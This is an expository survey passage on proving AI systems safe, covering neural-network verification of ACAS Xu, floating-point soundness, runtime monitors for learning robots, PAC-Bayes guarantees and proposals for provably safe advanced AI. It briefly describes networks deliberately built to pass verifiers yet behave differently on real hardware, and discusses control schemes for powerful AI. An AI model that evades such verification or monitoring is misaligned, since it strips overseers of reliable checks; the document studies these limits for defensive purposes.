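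The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes how engineers trained neural networks to imitate the table, which cut storage by a factor of 1,000. In simulations, the networks also made the system safer and more efficient.

The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores every advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Engineers can inspect every entry in a table, but a network also produces scores for all the points between those entries. Tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out a bad advisory at an untested point.

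### Two cases for every unit

Each network contains 300 units. A unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula.

Here is a network with one input, *x*, and two units:

```
first unit  = max(0, x − 1)
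second unit = max(0, x − 3)
output      = first unit − 2 × second unit
```

Suppose *x* can be anything from 0 to 4, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 2. The first unit is at most 3 and the second is at least 0, but this shows only that the output is at most 3. To do better, we consider the cases separately:

- If both units are off, the output is 0.
- If only the first unit is on, *x* is between 1 and 3. The output is *x* − 1, which is at most 2.
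- If both units are on, *x* is at least 3. The output is (*x* − 1) − 2(*x* − 3) = 5 − *x*, which is at most 2.
- The second unit can't be on while the first is off, because *x* would have to be at least 3 and at most 1.

This proves the claim for infinitely many values of *x*. If we had claimed that the output never exceeds 1.5, we would have found a counterexample in the second case, such as *x* = 2.8, where the output is 1.8.

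With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that violates the property, using an extended form of the simplex method. At first it lets units break the on-or-off rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only if it has to repair the same unit repeatedly. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units, just as turning on the second unit in the example forces the first one on. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. But Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

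One property tested was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under 8 hours in total.

Some properties did not hold. After a "weak left" advisory, and with plenty of vertical separation, one network was supposed to answer either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which it gave a different answer, contrary to the table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. This was false for 35 of the 36 networks with a result, but the mistake was in the specification. The researchers later decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, because they have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory.

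Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property from this set within the limit of 116 seconds per combination, often in only a few seconds. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. One of the three tools, Vibecheck, is largely the work of an AI coding agent, which two researchers at Stony Brook University used to build it in two months. It came second in the whole competition.

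### From one answer to a whole encounter

A theorem about a single advisory does not show that the aircraft will avoid each other. A network could alternate between "strong left" and "strong right" every second while an intruder approaches from straight ahead. It would never output "clear of conflict", so it would satisfy the property that Reluplex proved, but the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder. Ruling out collisions requires closed-loop analysis, which covers the network and the aircraft together, because each turn changes the inputs for the next advisory.

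Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to verify the system for the full range of speeds and directions. To make the problem as easy for the system as they could, they assumed that the sensors were perfect, its aircraft followed every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

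Their method rounds the positions, speeds and directions to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so its answer to each can be found by running it, without analyzing its units. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups and worked backwards from each group, one second at a time. At every step they kept only the situations in which the network would have given the advisory that led to the collision. If a chain of these steps reaches back to a moment when the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, the system can fail to prevent that collision. If no chain does, the version with rounded inputs is safe.

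The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then ran the same encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. The intruder was then directly behind the aircraft, where the network's input for the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. This input had changed by its full range, although the intruder had hardly moved. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

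They did prove that the version with rounded inputs is safe if the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. However, few unmanned aircraft fly that fast (about 680 to 820 mph, close to the speed of sound). They found another collision at 964 feet per second when using the original networks.

Random testing would have missed much of this. Under the same ideal assumptions, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average when the two aircraft were always at the same altitude as each other. When their vertical separation was changing, most batches produced none. Engineers usually evaluate such systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them. As with Cruise's safety record, a good average doesn't show that the system never causes a collision.

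### Computer arithmetic

Most verifiers prove theorems about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each step. The common 64-bit format, for example, can store 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 but nothing in between. As a result, the order in which a computer adds three numbers can change the answer:

```
(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1
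```

In the first line, the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³, so the 1 disappears. Each unit in a network adds many numbers, and fast hardware splits the work among many processors, so the order of addition can differ between machines or between two runs on the same machine.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two standards for a verifier. A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it approves is true of the exact network, and practically sound if every property it approves is true of the network as it runs, with the rounding and variation of its hardware and software. They proved that a verifier can meet the first standard without meeting the second. They also built networks that passed verification but behaved very differently in a particular computing environment, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

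Those networks were built to deceive, so the experiment is mainly a warning about networks from an untrusted supplier. It doesn't show how often rounding changes the answers of a network that engineers trained in good faith. For such a network, Duhem's condition suggests a remedy. Suppose engineers prove that rounding never shifts a score by more than 0.001. If they also prove, in exact arithmetic, that the right advisory's score is better than every other by more than 0.002, the real computer will still choose that advisory.

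The limit on rounding error is hard to prove for every order in which the hardware might add the numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible solution. Bak and Tran's method of running the network on every rounded input also avoids the problem, but only if the aircraft's computer always gives the same answers as the one used for checking.

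Verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was too slow, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee a correct result. The competition's organisers have a similar problem with counterexamples, because an input very close to the boundary may violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. They now run every counterexample on a fixed version of the same software, but Ladner and colleagues accept that the answer in the closest cases depends on the implementation.

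The tools can also have ordinary bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers want every tool to eventually supply a proof that a separate program can check, as mathematicians already use Lean to check theirs.

### Sensors, pilots and the five challenges

Even a closed-loop proof that allowed for rounding would depend on a model of the sensors. At the edge of the system's range, a one-degree error in the intruder's direction misplaces the intruder by about 1,060 feet, more than twice the distance that counts as a collision. The error may be harmless because it shrinks as the aircraft approach each other and the system gives a new advisory every second, but someone would have to prove that. A proof would also have to allow for late or inexact turns. Bak and Tran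 mention an earlier method that can do so, but its users had applied it to a simpler system, with smaller networks and a fixed speed for each aircraft.

Bak and Tran's two results both assume perfect sensors and pilots who obey perfectly. A collision under these assumptions is strong evidence against the design, but a proof of safety under them is much weaker evidence for it, because real sensors and pilots will do worse. Any proof must also assume something about the intruder, since a faster aircraft can always hit a slower one if its pilot is determined to.

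Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, put the modelling of the surroundings first among five challenges for anyone who wants proofs about AI systems. They matched each challenge with a principle for dealing with it:

| Challenge | Principle |
|---|---|
| Modelling the environment, including people | Identify the assumptions the system depends on, check them while it runs, and keep collecting data |
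| Stating precisely what the system should do | Specify the behaviour of the whole system, not of the learned part alone |
| Modelling a system that learns | Replace the learned part with a simpler description, and get explanations of its outputs |
| Making the tools for training, testing and verification fast enough | Use random sampling, and measure how well a property holds as well as whether it holds |
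| Designing systems that are correct from the start | Build learned parts from specifications, and combine proofs at the design stage with checks during operation |

ACAS Xu is an easy case by these standards. Its designers could list the inputs and their ranges, they had a table to compare the networks with, and the networks no longer learn. Seshia and colleagues take most of their examples from driving, where it may be impossible even to list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic. To be cautious, engineers could allow for any behaviour, but the verifier would then report so many unrealistic dangers that nobody could use the results.

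The history of ACAS Xu supports their second principle. The requirement that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other is easier to justify than any rule about a network's scores, and checking it revealed collisions that checks on single answers had missed. Their first principle calls for a runtime monitor, a program that checks the assumptions while the system runs. In Bak and Tran's model, for instance, the monitor could check that the intruder is still flying straight, but it would still need a safe response if the intruder turned.

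### Larger networks

Lee doubted that anyone would prove much about the inside of a large neural network. Verifiers have since made a lot of progress, and more researchers are working on them. Eight teams took part in the previous year's competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven did in 2026. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, achieved these results:

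| Networks | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | What each property covers | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A range of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 | Tiny changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Tiny changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |

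The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but each theorem about it covers only images that are almost identical to a particular photograph. For example, a proof might show that the network still recognises one picture of a dog after small changes to some pixels.

A network's design also affects how hard it is to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input, so sorting their units into on and off is not enough to verify them. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, yet most tools failed on many of the properties. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold. This may be a real advance, but the people who set the problems had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples,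 so a tool that approved false properties might not have been caught.

The largest openly available language models have about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 14 million times as many as those transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a method that tries to show that the next word from GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers representing a short text change very slightly. The method multiplies an estimate of the possible error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at one size of change, but some of its certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40%, and the researchers found no wrong certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. The factor comes from experiments and not from a theorem, so these results are useful evidence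 but not a formal guarantee.

Even with faster verifiers, researchers would still have to decide what to prove about language. One set of problems in the competition concerns small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers who set these problems took a sentence, produced many variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew a box around all the lists and asked whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

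The best tools settled all 1,080 of these problems and found that the property fails in 662. But some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a failure doesn't always mean that a real question would make the network err. Where the property holds, someone could still phrase the same question in a way the researchers hadn't thought of, and the resulting point might lie outside the box.

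## Learning robots with bounds on their error

Bak and Tran's proof about ACAS Xu assumed that an aircraft turns exactly as instructed. Real robots never do exactly what their equations predict, because wheels slip, batteries run down and grippers close a little late. Engineers can allow for this by bounding the model's error, by having the robot check the model while it runs, or by relying on a sample of past experience instead of a complete model. Each approach leads to theorems about imperfect machines, but those theorems depend on an assumption that nobody can prove.

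### Staying close to the model

Computer scientists call two systems bisimilar if each can match every move the other makes, so that an observer never sees a difference. A robot and its model always fail this test. Girard and Pappas (2007) relaxed it in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, requiring only that the two systems look similar at the start and stay similar.

Their definition pairs up states of the two systems. The pairing is an approximate bisimulation with precision δ if every pair meets these conditions:

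- The two states look at most δ apart to an observer.
- Whatever move the first system makes, the second can make a move of the same kind, and the resulting states are also a pair.
- The same holds with the two systems swapped.

The systems are approximately bisimilar if every starting state of each has a partner among the starting states of the other. When δ = 0, this is the original, exact definition of bisimilarity.

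Suppose engineers prove that a model always stays more than 20 cm from a wall, and that the robot and the model are approximately bisimilar with a precision of 5 cm. The robot then always stays more than 15 cm from the wall.

A cart on a track shows where a figure like 5 cm comes from. A controller drives the cart towards a moving target, setting its speed in metres per second to twice its distance from the target in metres. A real cart and a model cart start together and follow the same target, but slipping wheels can change the real cart's speed by up to 0.1 metres per second. If the slip carries the real cart ahead of the model, the controller drives it more slowly than the model, by twice the gap between them. At a gap of 0.05 metres, this correction is 0.1 metres per second, which cancels the worst possible slip, so the gap never exceeds 0.05 metres, or 5 cm.

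In general, if a system shrinks its errors at rate *r* and its model is wrong by at most *w*, the remaining error settles at or below *w*/*r*. The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) proves a version of this for a large class of systems.

Other systems push errors apart. If a robot balances a pole without watching it, the pole falls faster the further it leans. The table gives the largest possible gap, in metres, for a model that is wrong by up to 0.1 metres per second:

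| What the system does to errors | After 1 second | After 3 seconds | After 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls them together at rate 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leaves them alone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Pushes them apart at rate 2 | 0.3 | 20 | 1,100 |

The cart that shrinks errors meets Duhem's condition for all time. Its engineers can also work backwards. If they can tolerate a gap of 0.3 metres, they can tolerate a slip of 0.6 metres per second. For a system that amplifies errors, the bound grows without limit, and halving the model's error delays a large gap by only about a third of a second. Such a system may still stay inside a safe region, as the chaotic insect population did, but no model can predict its path for long.

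Girard and Pappas wanted to replace complicated models with simpler ones that a verifier can handle. The error bounds add, so if a simple model stays within 2 cm of a detailed one, and the detailed one stays within 5 cm of the robot, the simple model stays within 7 cm of the robot. *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) describes a further step for systems that are stable in roughly the cart's sense. Engineers can build a model with finitely many states that stays within a chosen distance of the original system, automatically design a controller for the model, and convert that controller into one for the original system.

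This method does not prove how large the model's error is. Someone has to measure how much the wheels slip, and a measurement from a clean floor may be wrong for an oily one. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) estimates the error statistically and extends the estimate to situations outside the training data. It assumes that the distribution of errors changes gradually from one situation to the next, which is reasonable when a tyre wears slowly but not when the robot drives onto an oil patch.

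### A robot that checks its model

André Platzer, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, and Stefan Mitsch developed ModelPlex, a method that lets a machine check for such mismatches itself. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents it as a way to apply a safety proof about a model to a real machine.

ModelPlex turns the model into runtime monitors, formulas the machine can evaluate while it runs. A controller monitor checks that the verified controller could have chosen a proposed action. A model monitor checks afterwards that the result fits the model's equations. In the Mobileye example, the rear car should reach 21 metres per second and cover 10.25 metres during its response time. If the readings differ from these values, the model monitor reports a mismatch.

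ModelPlex also supplies a proof that if a monitor accepts a step, the model allows that step, though the monitors may give false alarms. Real sensors can't measure a distance of exactly 10.25 metres, so Mitsch and Platzer extended the method to uncertain readings in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018).

In 2018, Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combined ModelPlex with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Their method repeats these steps:

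1. The model monitor compares the last step with the model.
2. If the step fits, the learner may choose any action that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If it doesn't fit, the learner may choose any action at all.
4. The machine carries out the action, and the learner updates itself.

Fulton and Platzer proved that if the model is accurate, the machine never enters an unsafe state, even during training. The proof covers every action the learner is allowed to choose, so it holds for any learning algorithm, and Lee's worry about last month's software doesn't apply. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) had already proposed giving a learner a list of safe actions, but Fulton and Platzer's method also checks whether the list is still trustworthy.

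The third step removes all restrictions when something has gone wrong. Fulton and Platzer reasoned that if the model is wrong, there is no longer a reason to trust its list of safe actions. They also tested a version that rewards the learner for returning to a situation the model describes. In both versions, the guarantee ends when the check fails, and the machine has to rely on what it has learned.

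They tried the method on a simulated car that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy (the rule that chooses the car's actions) from 12,848 starting positions. In some tests, a fault moved the cars two units closer together in 5% of steps.

| Learner | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
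| Without monitors, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, random faults | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors, random faults | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all the crashes, but the car still lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting positions. The specification required only that the cars never collide, so a car that keeps dropping back satisfies it, just as a pump that never runs satisfies the water tank's specification. Fulton and Platzer point out that their method also found more steady policies than ordinary learning did, and they call the experiments preliminary.

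The faults caused all five remaining crashes. A model monitor can detect a fault only after it has happened, so if the cars are one unit apart when a fault moves them two units closer, the alarm comes too late. When faults occurred in half of all steps, crashes rose to 41, or to 34 with the version that tries to return to familiar situations.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the machine's path, calculates a statistical margin of error around the prediction, and triggers a safety override if any path within the margin would break the specification. The margin is reliable only if conditions have not changed by more than a fixed amount since engineers calibrated it.

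Like the safety switch in a driverless car, monitors also need accurate sensors. Fulton and Platzer assume that the learner can observe the whole state directly. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies a related drawback of the verified learning methods of the time, which worked only with hand-designed descriptions, such as distance and speed, and not directly with images.

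Sometimes no single model is right. In a follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer proposed ways to update the model while preserving the safety proof. This helps a robot that moves between different kinds of surroundings, but the robot still needs models of them.

### Probably approximately correct

Nobody has equations for every room a drone might fly through, but engineers can test the drone in a sample of rooms and record how often it crashes. Statistical learning theory can turn that record into a guarantee that the drone's policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). "Approximately" means that the policy may fail in a stated fraction of new environments. "Probably" allows for the chance that the sample is misleading, for example because its rooms are much easier than typical ones. Engineers choose the probability δ of being misled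 in this way, often 1%.

If engineers test one fixed policy in 1,000 random environments, the failure rate in the tests is a good guide to the future. Training makes this harder, because a learner that can choose among a huge number of policies may find one that happens to suit those 1,000 environments and no others. The PAC-Bayes bound corrects for this. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied it to robots:

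```
C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N) )
```

- *N* is the number of training environments.
- *C_S*(*P*) is the average cost in those environments. If a crash costs 1 and a success costs 0, this is the failure rate.
- *C_D*(*P*) is the expected cost in new environments from the same source.
- *P*₀ is a probability distribution over policies that engineers choose before they see any data, and *P* is the distribution after training. The robot draws its policy at random from *P*.
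- KL(*P*‖*P*₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved *P* away from *P*₀.

Suppose *P*₀ gives equal probability to 100 candidate policies, and training settles on one. The divergence is then ln 100, or about 4.6. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.08. If the policy failed in 5% of the training environments, engineers can be 99% confident that it will fail in at most about 13% of new ones. With 10,000 environments, the limit falls to about 8%. The bound holds for any choice of *P*₀, but a poor choice makes it weaker.

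Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone. They trained its policy in 1,000 simulated environments, which gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% in new environments, with 99% confidence. Then they flew the real drone for five seconds at a time among large cylinders in a netted area. It landed without a collision in 18 of 20 flights, or 90%.

The agreement is encouraging, but 20 flights is a small test. A drone with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99% could plausibly produce the same result. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover these flights, because they took place in a real room and the theorem is about environments from the simulator that produced the training data.

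Perception was also unusually easy. The drone had no sensor for detecting obstacles, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

Larger tests in simulation show how conservative the bound is. For a simulated ground robot with 100 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 82.2%, while the rate in 100,000 new environments was about 91.3%. With 10,000 training environments, the guarantee rose to 90.4%, close to the true rate of 91.7%. A neural network that learned to grasp 2,000 simulated objects had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%, and it picked up 82.0% of 1,000 new objects.

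A guarantee of 88.6% allows more than one crash in nine flights, far more than anyone would accept in a taxi. A stronger guarantee needs more data. With 100 candidate policies and a slightly tighter version of the formula, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million requires about 18 million training environments without a single failure. Majumdar and colleagues' simulations of the ground robot took about 0.01 seconds each, so a computer could run that many in about two days for each policy, but the resulting guarantee would apply only to the simulator.

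The theorem therefore assumes, without proof, that future environments come from the same source as the training ones. Majumdar and colleagues partly relaxed this assumption with a second bound, which allows the source to change by up to a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one test, the new environments tended to have larger obstacles. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 93.0% without a change and 80.3% with the largest change allowed. The second bound meets Duhem's condition, with probabilities in place of distances. But the researchers could calculate the size of the change only because they had written the program that generated the obstacles.

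### Guarantees for newer policies

More recent work uses the PAC-Bayes bound to train policies as well as certify them. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) combines the bound with a guarantee that the controlled system remains stable, and reports better performance in new conditions on artificial and robotic tasks.

*PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the bound to diffusion policies, one of the main ways of teaching robots from human demonstrations. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes the noise step by step until a sequence of movements is left. Adding a penalty based on the PAC-Bayes formula raised success rates on several simulated tasks, with the largest gains when there were few demonstrations or the task was complex. The researchers also ran the policy on a real robot arm.

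However, unlike the drone's method, this one does not guarantee a success rate. The bound limits the average error in removing noise, and a small error can still make a robot drop a cup. In one experiment, the researchers multiplied the divergence by 1/10,000, which made the formula useful for training but invalid as a bound. The theorem also requires drawing a network at random from *P*, but the robot used one with *P*'s average weights. The researchers used the theorem to design the training, but the evidence that the robot works comes from testing it.

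### When the future is different

Majumdar's group had already used an error bound to detect when the assumption behind it no longer held. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, trained a robot arm to pick up 500 simulated mugs and obtained a guarantee, with 99% confidence, that it would fail at most 10% of the time. If that limit holds, three failures in a row have a probability of at most one in a thousand, so a run of failures is strong evidence that conditions have changed.

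When the researchers gave a real robot arm bowls instead of mugs, their test detected the change after three attempts. It also detected a change when they spread the mugs over half a metre, a much wider range than in training. The test is designed not to respond to changes that don't affect the robot's performance, such as a new colour that doesn't alter its grip. But it relies on observing failures, so it is better suited to tasks where a failure does little harm, such as picking up bowls, than to driving a taxi.

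In 2026, a test of a system that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a photograph showed that a guarantee can fail badly without warning. The system's margins of error came from conformal prediction, a simple and popular statistical method. Suppose engineers have 99 images that they did not use for training. They sort the system's errors on these images by size and use the 90th smallest as the margin. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the margin. The method needs no equations and works for any network, but it requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the images is equally likely.

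*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) calibrated such margins on simulated images. On new simulated images, they contained the true answer 87.7–91.4% of the time, close to the intended 90%. The researchers then tested the margins on two sets of real images, taken under different lighting. For one version of the system, the margins for orientation contained the true answer only 21–27% of the time on one set and 9–13% on the other. The paper says "the guarantee itself is intact, and what broke is exchangeability". That is mathematically correct, but the navigation software of a docking spacecraft would still receive wrong estimates that look as confident as correct ones.

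General-purpose robot policies have a similar problem. A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) reports that a laboratory can download such a model, run the developers' own code on a task the model was trained on, and still see almost no successes. In simulation, the researchers changed one part of the setup at a time, such as the arm, the gripper or the camera position. The change in the wrist camera's view indicated the visual risk of a swap but missed physical failures, so a monitor that checked only for unfamiliar images would miss them too.

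The usual tests often hide such weaknesses. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) points out that LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, evaluates policies under conditions very close to those in training. The new version adds changes, some present from the start and others introduced while the robot is working.

Statisticians can correct a guarantee for a change in conditions, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains why engineers rarely manage it. Any correction requires a measure of how the new conditions relate to the old, such as how much more often each situation now occurs. Engineers might be able to estimate this for a handful of sensor readings, but it is very difficult for camera images with millions of pixels.

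A robot can also break the assumption by learning. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a margin calibrated on one policy's runs is valid only for that policy, because a new policy takes the robot into different situations. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds the same problem in groups of robots, where even updating the safety margins changes how the robots behave and can invalidate the data used to set those margins. So Lee's objection applies here after all, although Fulton and Platzer's method avoids it when the model is accurate.

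The proposed remedy for a single robot is to assume a limit on how much an update can worsen its errors, and to widen the margin by that amount. Engineers who retrain a robot every night therefore need either new calibration runs every morning or a reliable limit on how much one night's training can worsen the robot's errors.

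## Proposals to prove advanced AI systems safe

Robots and collision-avoidance systems have jobs that their designers can describe in advance. Some researchers also want proofs about AI systems that have no fixed job and may become more capable than the people in charge of them. The research institute MIRI studied self-modifying agents for this reason. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) explained that a proof can raise people's confidence in a system but can't guarantee that the system is safe. It corrected the many people who had thought MIRI was promising certainty.

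MIRI took its examples from cryptography, where designers have long advertised systems as "provably secure". In 1979 Michael Rabin published a system in which the sender squares a message and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two secret primes. He proved that any efficient way of undoing this would also give an efficient way of factoring *n*. The system's security therefore depends on the assumption that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved.

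Rabin's proof also did not account for an attacker who can trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Ron Rivest pointed out that this makes the system much easier to break. Suppose *n* is 77. The attacker squares 10, gets a remainder of 23, and asks the user to decrypt 23. The user may answer 45, because 45² also leaves a remainder of 23. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker now knows that the secret primes are 7 and 11. Rabin's theorem is correct and explains why the attack works. It shows that any means of decrypting messages can be used to factor *n*, and here the attacker uses the user's own machine to decrypt.

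Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a proof that it was secure. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break, because the four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. A proof assistant could have caught that error, but it would not have revealed Rivest's attack on Rabin's scheme.

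MIRI summed up its position on advanced AI as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely wouldn't. The cryptographic examples support the first claim but not the second, which is a bold prediction.

### Machines that demand a proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed what they called "the only path to controllable AGI". Powerful hardware would run a program or carry out an action only if there was a proof that the program or action obeyed rules set by people. The AI would have to find the proof, and a simple checker that the AI had not written would verify it. The AI's motives would then matter much less, because even a superintelligent machine can't prove a false theorem from true axioms.

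The plan has three main parts:

- Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, is a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification.
- Provably compliant hardware runs only code of this kind.
- A provable contract is a set of rules that secure hardware checks before a device acts. Such contracts could govern drones, chip factories and laboratories.

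Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most of the programs people finally used would be ordinary code rather than neural networks. Neural networks would first learn a task, and other AI tools would then convert what they had learned into code that is easier to verify. Nobody has yet done this with a leading language model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, doubted in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that ordinary code would ever match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

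Tegmark and Omohundro also argued that only proof would be enough. Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems, implies that if a statement is true in every situation that fits some axioms, then the axioms prove it. They inferred that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

This is right about a computer whose every state and step the axioms describe, but not about the physical world, where axioms leave things out. If we delete the axiom about the top speed of the water tank's pump, we can no longer prove that the tank never overflows. The theorem then implies that some imaginary tank with a faster pump would overflow, but the real tank is as safe as before.

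### World model, specification and verifier

The following year, Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers in a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). It describes a family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

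They graded each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels:

| Component | Near the bottom | Higher up | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | No model, because the specification covers every possible world (5) |
| Specification (levels 0–7) | Human judges' intuitions (1) | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties (3) | Everything that people might want, in every context (7) |
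| Verifier (levels 0–10) | Improvised tests (1) | A search that shows how much it has left uncovered (8) | A proof short enough for people to read (10) |

They require a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. A level 9 verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which need not be zero.

A footnote gives an example of how such a probability could allow for errors in the world model. Suppose engineers prove that a system is safe for *n* steps if the model is right, and have reason to believe the model goes wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The real system is then safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps, which a system taking one step a second would complete in about 12 days. As with driverless cars, people have to estimate ε from experience. Dalrymple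 and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a limited time, after which it would have to pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

In these proposals, the world model could allow each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for all of them, so nobody would need to write an accurate model of a human being. Mobileye's rule for driverless cars treats pedestrians this way, and it involves the same trade-off between caution and usefulness.

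They also answered the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argued that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, someone must be able to model the world it operates in accurately enough. But such an AI might keep its knowledge in a form that no person or verifier can use. It could also do great damage with a plan that goes wrong, which requires no accurate model.

### Screening a DNA order

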